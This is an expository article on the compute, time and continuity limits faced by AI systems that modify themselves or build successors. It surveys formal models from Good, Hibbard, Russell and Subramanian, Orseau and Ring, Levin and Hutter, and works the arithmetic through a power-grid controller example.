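# Resource and continuity limits on AI systems that modify themselves or build successors

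## What does it mean for a system to keep running while it changes itself?

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself. It may rewrite its own program, change the tools and notes it works with, or help build the system that will replace it. It usually has other work that continues during the improvement, and both use the same processors, memory, electricity and money. Eventually the new version also has to take over the old one's work without interrupting it. Theorists study these constraints in formal models of agents that rewrite themselves, and engineers meet them whenever they upgrade a machine that has to keep running. How much these constraints limit the pace and extent of self-improvement is still an open question.

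The program that controls a power grid is a simple example. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so every few seconds the program reads measurements from the network and sends each power station a set point, the output the station should aim for. If the program stops for long, the grid drifts out of balance and may black out. If the program can also improve itself, such as by finding a better way to forecast demand, it has to keep controlling the grid while it does so.

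### Agents, policies and successors

An agent is a system that pursues a goal in a loop, observing, acting, and observing the result before it acts again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) count a language model as an agent when it has tools and memory and runs in a loop until some stopping condition is met, but not when it only answers one request. The agent's policy is the rule or program that turns what it has observed into what it does next. The grid program's policy takes in the record of measurements and returns set points. In the formal literature, a policy often gives the probability that the agent takes each possible action, given everything that has happened so far, instead of returning a single action.

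Most agents today have a language model at the centre and a harness around it. The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, accordingly describe an agent by its model, its harness and the environment in which it works. They use a separate word, "improver", for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes, and write one round of improvement as

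Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the part that changes, I the improver, Φ the feedback that guides it, and k the version number. The notation is bare, but it keeps apart two things that people easily run together. A grid program that forecasts demand more accurately is a better X. It is not thereby any better at writing forecasting programs, so I may stay exactly as it was.

A self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own program, weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network), memory or tools. A successor is a separate new system that an existing one builds, or helps to build, to take over its work. Neither is necessarily an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) uses "self-modification" more narrowly in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, limiting it to changes that leave the underlying algorithm alone, as when a virus scrambles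 its own code to escape detection. He reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that improves its own ability to improve. By that standard, a program that buys more memory has not improved recursively, but one that designs a faster kind of memory might have.

### Three ways to change

The grid program could edit itself in place, overwriting its forecasting routine between one round of set points and the next. This needs little extra hardware because only one copy of the program exists, but it also means that a bad edit damages the running program, and possibly the part that would have to undo the edit. *Failure of EMS While Performing Database Update* (2013), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, describes how a utility's control system failed while staff were updating its database. The primary and backup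 control centres were so closely integrated that a fault in one could spread to the other. The remedy was to give each centre its own database and update them independently. People made the update in this case, but a program that edited itself would face the same hazard.

A safer course is to build the new version beside the old one. The old program keeps running the grid while the new one receives the same measurements and computes set points without sending them. Once the new version has done well enough, control passes to it; "handover" refers to both that moment and the procedure for it. If the new version then misbehaves, the old one is still available. However, both systems need space, power and attention at the same time. NERC's *Loss of EMS Due to RTU LAN and UPS Failure* (2015) describes a utility that had to run two control systems at once while it replaced its hardware. Its backup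 power supply was too small for the load. A temporary unit later failed, and the operators could not monitor their system for 50 minutes.

An agent can also improve itself without changing its most expensive part, the weights of its model. Suppose the grid program contains a language model that reads weather reports and maintenance notices. The agent could rewrite the model's instructions, add a tool that estimates solar output, or save a note that a large factory closes every August. These instructions, tools and notes are part of the agent's harness. Chen and colleagues regard changing the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because both people and the agent can read and edit it. Changes to the harness also accumulate across sessions, whereas a corrected answer disappears when the task ends and a change to the weights made during use lasts only for a session.

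These routes overlap, since an agent can edit its harness in place or assemble a second one and switch to it. Changing the harness still deserves separate treatment because it is quick and takes few resources, and because every gain depends on how the same model uses the harness, so a better tool doesn't help if the model can't tell when to call it.

### What has to carry on, and what it costs

A system can continue through a change in three respects. It has continuity of operation if the change causes no harmful gap in its work, continuity of state if it loses nothing it needs, and continuity of purpose if it pursues the same task afterwards. Each can fail separately, and maintaining each requires its own resources, which may be time, memory, energy, money or compute (processing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it).

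Whether an interruption in operation is harmful depends on how long it lasts. The grid program can probably miss one round of set points without consequence, but not an hour of them. Suppose that a round lasts four seconds and that calculating the set points takes three. The program can then use only one second in four for self-improvement, so a project that needs ten hours of calculation takes forty. The operator could buy a second computer and finish in ten hours, but this would take more money and electricity.

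State covers everything the program has learned while running: which power stations are under repair, which instructions await confirmation, how wrong recent forecasts were. A successor needs all this in a form it can read. Copying it takes memory and time. If the transfer takes ten minutes, 150 rounds of new measurements arrive in the meantime, and the successor has to catch up on those too. Translation can go wrong even when copying succeeds. A 2023 incident in NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* began with a routine quarterly update of a utility's model. An error in translating the model caused the program that controls generation to send invalid set points to power stations. The program kept running throughout, so by the definitions above it maintained operation in the narrow sense but not continuity of state.

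Purpose is harder to check, since a new version may run smoothly and keep all its memory but still do a different job. Suppose the old grid program kept expensive reserve capacity for emergencies, and the improvement process scored candidates on average cost alone. The winning candidate might cut the reserve. It would look like a success on ordinary days, and only a rare emergency would expose the difference. Guarding against this takes tests on rare cases, formal proof, or expert review, all of which use compute or people's time and delay the handover.

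If a system repeatedly replaces most of its code, it is unclear what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Yampolskiy suggests thinking instead of a system that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. This works well enough for engineering. The grid's operator needs to know whether the new program will keep the reserve, not whether it is the same individual as the old one. But the approach depends on someone stating "the same goals" precisely enough to test.

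### Good's argument

The classic argument for expecting such a process to run very far comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

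Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), raises the possibility that a selfish machine would not want to design its own replacement. Good's answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, "for example, by becoming larger". The essay also considers whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, since a brain with too many neurons might have organisational problems it could not overcome, as firms and countries can when they grow too big. Good nonetheless thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

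Good's argument is weaker than "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that surpasses people at designing machines may still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if every machine in the series does build a better one, the gains may shrink. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one, however long the series continues. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this thesis as the key issue. Good did not argue for anything so specific, or say how long each round of design would take or what else the machine would have to do in the meantime.

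Later formal work covered some of what Good left out. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed the Gödel machine, which has a single life of discrete time steps and keeps acting in the world while it searches for a proof that a rewrite of its own code would be beneficial. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) went further and placed the agent inside its environment, which computes the agent, can alter it, and limits its time and memory.

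### Speed and extent

An intelligence explosion can fall short by being slow or by stopping early. Its speed is the amount of improvement per unit of time, and its extent is the level it finally reaches. A limit on one does not necessarily limit the other.

Yudkowsky uses the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, to introduce the arithmetic of self-reinforcing growth, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If every neutron had been released immediately, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast. Waiting for tests or for a handover could slow self-improvement in the same way.

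Self-improvement can be limited in extent even when there is no delay. In the pessimistic scenario that Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", an amount of work w on self-improvement returns only log(w), and reinvesting that return yields log(w + log(w)). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and another round changes nothing in the third decimal place, however fast the rounds are. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time and 3% the second, and soon it would gain nothing.

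The grid program could face both kinds of limit. Reserving three of every four seconds for ordinary work slows improvement without lowering the level the program could eventually reach, whereas a fixed memory may cap that level however long the program runs. But if the hardware wears out or the budget ends after five years, a program that improves more slowly will also have improved less by then.

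### The system that improves now includes people

Good's machine and the self-editing grid program are single systems that do everything themselves, but in most current work people still do part of the job. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed examine loops in which an automatic signal guides the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. They have the least evidence about the most advanced work, because outsiders see only what the leading laboratories publish.

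Anthropic is one of those laboratories. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that the company is not there yet. By May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. People still chose the goals and judged which results to trust, and their review of the code had become a new bottleneck. In this case, the system that keeps running while it changes is the whole company, including its models, engineers, data centres and paying customers.

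The speed of such a process is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful for the estimate. The estimate also covers only the speed of progress, and a doubled speed is compatible with almost any final level of capability.

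## Why would a system with limited resources change itself at all?

An agent that could always work out the best thing to do would have no reason to rewrite itself. Hibbard proved this for an idealised agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) and restated the result as Proposition 8.1 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Real systems have reasons to change themselves because they do not meet the proof's assumptions.

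At each time step, Hibbard's agent takes in the history h, which is everything it has done and observed so far. It returns an action a′ and the policy π′ that it will use from the next step on. If it returns its present policy, it leaves itself unchanged. Two equations give the value of a policy π:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

The first equation adds the utility of the present history, u(h), to the value of what follows. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The second equation averages over the observations o that might follow an action a, weighting each by the probability ρ that the agent assigns to it. The agent, π*, always returns the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

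Hibbard assumes that the agent has enough resources to calculate these values, and that the environment can interact with it only through observations and actions, so nothing outside can read or overwrite its program. He also assumes that the agent keeps its old policy unless another is strictly better.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ is worth strictly more than anything the agent can do while keeping π*. Let both policies start with the same action. The action's value is an average over the observations that might follow, so after at least one of them π′ must be worth more than π*. The history and its utility are the same under both policies, so the difference must come from what they do next. π′ must therefore return a more valuable pair of action and next policy than π* does, which contradicts the definition of π* as the policy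 that returns the most valuable pair.

The agent can still learn under this result. A policy here specifies an action for every possible history, so a grid program that forecasts better after a year of data may still be following its original policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* about standard learning algorithms, whose choices change with experience under a single policy.

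Everitt and colleagues also showed that the proof does not need the strict-gain assumption. They proved that an agent that starts out optimal will make only harmless changes, however it breaks ties, as long as it foresees how a change will affect its later actions and judges the outcome by its present utility function. They add that some changes may be useful because they save computation time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Hibbard's equations give no value to this saving because they do not account for the resources that computation uses.

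### What would more computing power be worth?

Any real agent has limited computing resources. In Hibbard's framework, the resources needed to find the best model of the environment grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a limited agent has to approximate. More compute would make its approximations more accurate, which gives it a reason to acquire more. Hibbard accepts that Proposition 8.1 no longer applies to such an agent.

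The same shortage makes it hard for the agent to evaluate acquiring more compute. To find out how it would act with more, it would have to do calculations that it lacks the compute for. It could do them slowly, but, as Hibbard notes in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, the environment keeps changing in the meantime. Suppose the grid program, which has one spare second in each four-second round, is considering a better forecasting method that needs twelve seconds of calculation per round on the present computer. An hour contains 900 rounds, so simulating one hour of the improved program takes three hours of calculation. Using only its spare seconds, the program would need twelve hours to finish.

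Hibbard's remedy is a learned self-model. At each step, the agent calculates how much discounted utility followed each past action and adds these values to its record as if it had observed them. It then searches for a short program that predicts the enlarged record well, and uses it to estimate the value of each possible next action. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an action followed by utility of 0.4 at every step has a value of 4. If the agent adds memory and then receives utility of 0.6 at every step, that action has a value of 6. After enough such cases, the agent can estimate the value of more memory without simulating the agent it would become.

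Hibbard's evidence that this could work comes from chess. Ferreira found an approximate relation between how deeply a chess program searches and its Elo rating, so programmers can predict an improved program's strength before building it. Chess is a favourable case because search depth is a single number that programmers can vary at will. A self-model has much less evidence for predicting the effects of a kind of change the agent has never made. Hibbard therefore proposes a training stage in which the designers force various self-improvements on the agent so that it can learn their effects. In a system already in use, each of these trials would use resources and might do damage.

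### The best program for a given machine

Hibbard starts from an ideal agent and then approximates it, whereas Russell and Subramanian start from the machine in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent would take the best action at every instant, which is impossible when choosing takes time. A chess program that eventually finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the agent select the best calculations to perform before each decision is not enough either, because that selection also takes time and is often harder than the decision itself.

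Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. A machine M can run a certain set of programs. Each program l, running on M in a range of environments E, produces a stream of actions, including null actions while it is still calculating. Its value V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of the resulting history. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value among those that M can run:

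l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that run on M

Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces it, and feasible on a given machine if a program running on that machine produces it at the right moment. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs. None of them plays perfectly, and a program that searched every game to its end would lose on time, but at least one has the best expected score.

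In one of their smaller examples, an agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes two seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the second takes five seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and earns 0.7. A deadline falls at random within ten seconds, and the agent then uses the best answer it has finished. Running only the seven-second rule earns 0.21 on average, because it finishes before the deadline only 30% of the time. Running the two-second rule and then the five-second rule earns 0.25, and no other sequence does better.

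On a machine twice as fast, the same arithmetic gives 0.375 for that sequence and 0.455 for the slowest rule alone. The best program has changed, even though the task and the goal are the same. An agent that acquires a faster processor thus has a reason to change its policy too, because keeping the old one would waste part of the gain.

The choice of program also matters when the hardware stays the same. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must process each letter before the next arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing resources.

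A bounded-optimal program is the best program its machine can run, so if designers could find and install one at the start, it would not need to modify itself. In practice they rarely can, which leaves room for later improvement. Russell and Subramanian also describe a case in which no single design stays best. If a learning agent's program is too small for its environment, it may have to plan over a shorter horizon and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete".

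### A policy that outputs its own replacement

Orseau and Ring assumed that bounded optimality already covers programs that rewrite themselves, and made the rewriting explicit. They limit the agent to t̃ computation steps per interaction with its environment and l̃ bits of memory, which must hold both its program and its working data.

At step t, the policy πₜ receives the latest observation, oₜ₋₁, and must output an action aₜ and the policy πₜ₊₁ that will run at the next step. If it doesn't finish within t̃ steps and l̃ bits, default values replace its output. The defaults work like a fallback policy, the known behaviour a system uses when it has found nothing better in time, although the definition doesn't require them to be safe.

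Since the policy receives only the latest observation, the agent can remember anything older only by writing it into the next policy. Even taking a note is therefore a self-modification. Notes and code share the same limited space, so a longer program leaves less room for memory. If l̃ is 1,000 bits and the program fills 900, the agent can store 100 bits about its past.

Write h for the history before step t, and h′ for the same history with aₜ and the new observation oₜ added. The value of a policy is then:

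V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(⟨aₜ, πₜ₊₁⟩ | oₜ₋₁) × Σ ρ(oₜ | h aₜ) [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)]

The first sum runs over every pair of an action and a next policy, and πₜ(…) is the probability that the present policy outputs that pair. The second sum runs over the observations that might follow, each with its probability ρ. Inside the brackets, u(h′) is the utility of the extended history, between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t, where the weights over all steps add up to one. The last term is the value of everything after this step, and it contains πₜ₊₁ because the system will be running the new policy by then.

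A small example shows how the formula compares self-improvement with ordinary work. Suppose only three steps count. One policy uses all its computation on its task and earns 0.6 at each step. Another uses part of the first step to write a better next policy, so it earns 0.4 and then 0.9 twice. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the policy that never changes scores 0.6 and the one that improves itself scores 0.65. With weights of 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the scores are 0.6 and 0.525, so self-improvement is the worse choice. The formula has no separate penalty for computation. Writing the better policy lowers the score only through the utility that the agent fails to earn in the meantime.

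The optimal agent is the starting policy with the highest value that fits within t̃ and l̃. No program can calculate which policy that is, because ρ covers an unlimited range of possible environments, but the policy is itself an ordinary program that the machine can run. Hibbard's agent compares every possible policy at every step, whereas here the comparison takes place once, outside the agent. The agent then makes only the changes to itself that its starting program leads to.

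### An agent that its environment computes

In this definition the environment still cannot change the agent's program, and the limits on time and memory are given no source. Orseau and Ring removed these idealisations in two stages. They first placed the agent's code and memory in the environment. The agent only proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the actual one, which may differ because an engineer has installed an update or because something has damaged the memory. No agent can then do at least as well as every other in all environments, because for any given agent, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1.

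At that stage a separate computer of unlimited power still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring then had the environment do this as well. Actions, observations and policies merge into a single sequence of agent states. If h now stands for the sequence so far and π for the next state, the value is:

V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γₜ u(hπ) + V(hπ)]

Here ρ gives the probability that the world turns the agent into π, either through the agent's own computation or outside interference. The time limit t̃ is gone, because the environment determines how much computation takes place. The memory limit l̃ is the number of bits the programmers are willing to write for the starting program, and later versions can be longer. Such an agent can also improve its own hardware, an effect that the proof-searching Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber defined it, cannot predict.

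Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once according to the same local rule. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square patch of l̃ cells. Its programmers choose the starting state of the patch, and the cells around it may start in any state. Utility is 1 as long as the "heart", a critical part of the patch, keeps its pattern, and 0 after that.

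Suppose the patch is ten cells by ten and the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. The rules of Life preserve such a block unless something disturbs it, so on an otherwise empty grid the block alone is an optimal agent without doing anything. But gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy it. The other 96 cells then have to detect a glider and block it, or move the heart out of its way. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks, so if it starts 20 cells away along a diagonal, the agent has 80 ticks to respond.

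The best starting patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, weighting possible surroundings by their probability under ρ. The patch need not contain a description of its goal. Any of its cells may change at each tick, so it has no separate moments for working and for modifying itself. Every cell outside the heart can change without loss of utility, and the heart may drift away from where it started. After a few ticks, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid.

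### A definition without a method

This framework lets us ask where an agent ends, what its death would mean, and which environments would probably have produced it, rather than taking its existence and boundary as given, as earlier models did. The framework also avoids a self-reference problem. An agent that is part of the world changes the world by calculating, so a full prediction of the consequences of its actions would have to include the prediction itself. Orseau and Ring's formula assigns a value to each whole agent from outside, and the best agent may reason about itself or not, whichever works better.

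The framework provides no way to find that agent. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", and Hibbard objects that they provide no means of calculating it. Even with ρ, the ten-by-ten patch would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting states, or about 10³⁰, and the definition offers no shortcut for searching them. Russell and Subramanian do provide methods, but only for programs that are lists of ready-made rules. When the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within a given period, they can find the best sequence of n rules in a time that grows no faster than n³.

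An agent inside the world also has trouble estimating ρ for itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that such an agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it. Standard guarantees about learning usually assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, which is not the case here. Unlimited computing power would not necessarily solve the problem. AIXI, a theoretical agent with no resource limits, considers every environment in a very broad computable class, but a world containing a second AIXI falls outside that class (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

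Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that earlier work on embedded versions of AIXI neglected learning under limited capacity. Their agent is a finite automaton inside a larger computation, again with the Game of Life as an example, and its internal state corresponds to a neural network's weights. They score it on "interactivity", which is higher when the agent's behaviour grows more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. An agent that stops learning is suboptimal on this measure however large it is, so extra hardware never removes the reason to keep changing. In their experiments, deep linear networks sustained more interactivity as they grew, but deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain it, so capacity alone did not keep agents learning. The need for endless change depends on the goal, however. A two-by-two block on an empty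 grid gets a perfect score on Orseau and Ring's measure without ever changing.

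## How much of its capacity can a running system spend on improving itself?

A system that has to keep working can improve itself only with the capacity that its work leaves over. The smallest share of capacity that it must keep on its ordinary task at all times is its service floor, m. If the system can do C units of work a day and a successor takes W units to build, building takes at least

W / ((1 − m)C) days

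Suppose the whole machine could build the successor in 24 days, an illustrative figure. With no service floor the project takes 24 days, with a floor of 0.4 it takes 40, and with a floor of 0.8 it takes 120. The grid program needs three of every four seconds to compute its set points, so its floor is 0.75 and the project would take 96 days. These are minimum times, and they rise if the spare capacity comes in pieces too short to use.

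The spare capacity could also go to extra ordinary work, so using it for improvement has a cost. Suppose the system has T days of work left. It diverts a share f of its capacity for D days and afterwards runs s times as fast. It gives up fD days' worth of work and later gains (s − 1)(T − D), so the improvement pays only if

(s − 1)(T − D) > fD

A system with 100 days left to run that diverts a fifth of its capacity to improving itself for 30 days loses 6 days' worth of work. Over the remaining 70 days, a 5% speed-up adds back 3.5 days' worth and a 10% speed-up adds 7, so the system needs a speed-up of about 8.6% to break even.

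The same effort produces a larger gain if the system finishes the project sooner. At f = 0.6 the project takes 10 days instead of 30. It still uses 6 days' worth of work, but leaves 90 days in which to benefit instead of 70. A 7% speed-up then gains 6.3 days' worth of work, which is more than the project used. On the slower schedule it gains only 4.9, so the improvement is not worth making. A service floor of 0.8 rules out the faster schedule. A high floor thus delays every improvement and makes some no longer worthwhile.

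### How long to prepare

The break-even formula takes the size of the speed-up as given. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) let the speed-up depend on the effort put into producing it. Their program can spend time t_m planning how to attack a problem, which produces no part of the answer but reduces the time t_e needed to solve it. The total time, t_e + t_m + t_mm, also includes the time t_mm spent working out the best division between planning and solving.

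In the simplest case, the system does not plan and only decides when to stop. A doctor's diagnostic program gives a better answer the longer it runs, but the patient suffers from the delay. If the quality of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt) and each second of delay reduces its value by c, the best time to stop is after ln(k/c)/k seconds. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, that is 9.16 seconds, and the net value is 0.23. Doubling c cuts the time to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

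In one version of the model, planning for t_m seconds raises the rate of progress from k₀ to K = k₀ + l·t_m, and solving for t_e seconds then gives an answer of quality 1 − 1/(K·t_e). The best planning time makes K equal to the cube root of l²/c. If k₀ = 2, l = 1 and c = 0.001, the program should plan for 8 seconds and solve for 10, for a net value of 0.972. Without planning, it should solve for 22.4 seconds, for a net value of 0.955.

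The best share for preparation in this example is 8 seconds in 18, or 44%, but it depends heavily on the circumstances. It drops to zero if the program starts with a rate of 10, because its method is already good enough, or if the penalty for delay is 0.125 a second. A self-improving system should therefore spend less time on further improvement as its method gets better or its task becomes more urgent.

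### Levin search

Horvitz and Breese assume that designers can predict how much a given amount of planning will help. Designers usually can't make that prediction for a search for a better program. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that does not need it. The method applies to inversion problems, in which a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check. Factoring a large number is an example, since multiplying the factors checks the answer.

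Levin search runs every possible program at once and checks each one's output. A program l bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the time, so shorter programs get more. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer that runs the programs in rounds, each twice as long as the last. If an l-bit program solves the problem, this version takes less than 2^(l+1) times as long as that program would take to find and check its answer. For a 20-bit program that takes one second, the limit is about 24 days, and each additional bit doubles it.

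The factor does not grow with the size of the problem, which is why theorists call Levin search optimal, but it makes the method impractical for all but very short programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed a remedy in 1985 that Chedid considers underrated. The system stores its solutions to earlier problems, and new programs refer to them instead of repeating them, so the system gets better at finding programs as well as at its tasks. If this shortens the 20-bit program to 10 bits, the limit falls from 24 days to about 34 minutes.

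### Hutter's fixed split

Levin search is of no use when checking an answer takes as long as finding it. Marcus Hutter, who also devised the theoretical agent AIXI, got around this by searching through proofs. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from a program p* that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly. His algorithm looks for faster programs that provably give the same answers, and it keeps working on the present input x while it looks. Three processes share the machine:

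- Process A gets 10% and carries out a proof search, which means that it systematically generates formal proofs. Whenever a proof establishes that some program p always gives the same output as p*, and that a function t_p limits its running time, A puts the pair on a list.
- Process B gets 10% and calculates what each listed time limit comes to for the input x. It divides its time among the pairs as Levin search does, with shorter ones getting more. The program with the lowest limit so far becomes the current favourite.
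- Process C gets 80% and runs the favourite, which at first is p* itself. It runs it for 1 step, then starts again and runs for 2, then 4, 8 and so on, each time with whichever program is then the favourite. When a run finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

for every program p that has a suitable proof, including the fastest one. Here time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit t_p(x), while d_p and c_p are constants that do not depend on the input.

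The factor of 5 comes from the restarts and the 80% share. If the favourite needs 1,024 steps, the 1,024-step run fails, because a run must finish in fewer steps than C allows it, and C starts one of 2,048. Hutter counts the last run in full, so all the runs from 1 to 2,048 add up to 4,095 steps, about four times what the program needs. C gets only 80% of the machine, and 4 divided by 0.8 is 5. Restarting lets C drop a slow program for a better one without slowing down by more than this factor. Hutter notes that a larger share for C brings the factor close to 4. With 98% for C and 1% each for A and B, it is 4.08, but the constants become ten times as large.

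The main obstacle is the size of the constants, d_p and c_p. d_p is 40 × 2^n, where n is the combined length in bits of the program and its time limit. c_p is at least of the order of 40 × 2^(l+1), where l is the length of the proof in bits, with a further factor for checking the proofs. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, c_p is more than 10³⁰² steps. The algorithm comes within a factor of 5 of the best program only on inputs so large that this number is negligible, and no such input will ever arise in practice.

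Hutter notes that the search for proofs does not depend on the input, so a system that repeatedly faces the same kind of problem can save the state of process A and incur c_p only once. This helps a long-lived system, consistent with the break-even formula, but 10³⁰² steps are too many for any lifetime. Chedid's own variant merges the three processes into one loop, and its stated bound has no separate c_p. The wait remains, though, because the loop reaches a proof of l bits only once its rounds have grown to at least l·2^l steps. The bound assumes an input large enough to need that long anyway.

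Requiring a proof also limits what the algorithm can find. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. Hutter avoids this problem by considering only programs with a proof of correctness and a time limit. He also showed that among these programs, a longer one saves at most a fixed number of steps, because the shortest provably correct program, wrapped in his algorithm, gives the same kind of guarantee. The algorithm cannot fully improve itself, because it replaces only the program that C runs and leaves A, B and the 10/10/80 split unchanged. It also could not list itself as a candidate, since a formal proof of its correctness would prove that its own proof system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can also rewrite the part that searches, so it needs a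 rule for when to switch.

### A task with a proven ceiling

Hutter's example was multiplying two matrices, tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The standard method takes just under 2n³ arithmetic operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that takes about c·n^2.81, where c is a constant. Given only the standard method, Hutter's algorithm would match Strassen's to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices. In 2002 nobody knew whether any method could take only d·n² log n operations, for some constant d. If one existed, Hutter wrote, his algorithm would match it too, even before anyone discovered it.

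Hutter's imagined method, which would multiply two n × n matrices in d·n² log n steps, does not exist. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof also sets a minimum for every n of at least 2. Multiplying the matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Because the fourth root of n eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, this minimum exceeds d·n² log n for large enough n, whatever the constant d. With d = 1 and natural logarithms, it does so for every n above about half a million.

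Matrix multiplication methods can come arbitrarily close to the limit. OpenAI published this result in October, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out an algorithm the same month. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the standard method takes 10¹² operations, Strassen's takes about 1.7 × 10¹¹, and a method at the new exponent of 9/4 takes 10⁹. No further search can lower the exponent. A system that had reached it could still look for smaller constants, but Hutter's algorithm would keep using a fifth of the machine's capacity for the search, regardless of the prospects for improvement.

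The constants may matter more than the exponent. Hutter remarked that people did not use Strassen's method because its constant made it slower than the standard one at every practical size, and Maier expects the new result to have no effect on practical computing. The way OpenAI's AI reached that result is more encouraging for proof search. The lower-bound paper is 111 pages long, or well over a million bits, and no machine could enumerate all the shorter texts before reaching it. Hutter had suggested that better theorem provers would shrink his constants, and this is a striking example. Such a search lacks his guarantee, though, because a prover that skips most proofs may skip the one required.

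### Priorities that change with the load

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) replaced the fixed split with a queue. Their system divides all its work, from predicting an event to learning a new rule, into small jobs, and the processors always take the job with the highest priority. The system stores its knowledge as "models", small rules that link a cause to an effect. It can run a model forwards to make a prediction or backwards to turn a goal into a sub-goal.

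The system sets the priority of a prediction job by multiplying the urgency of the observation, the likelihood that it is true, and the usefulness of the model for the system's present goals. Urgency rises as an observation's deadline approaches. Likelihood depends on the reliability of the models behind the observation. A model's reliability is the number of its correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions, so a model that was right in its only trial scores 1/2, and one that was right 90 times in 100 scores 0.89. New models therefore start with little influence, and the system can add them without first proving that they help. It later discards those that predict badly.

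Learning jobs wait in the same queue. If the success rate for a kind of prediction falls from 90% to 70%, the jobs that look for new models gain priority in proportion to the drop. They gain no priority while the success rate stays near its best level. An unexplained rise in success at some kind of goal also prompts learning.

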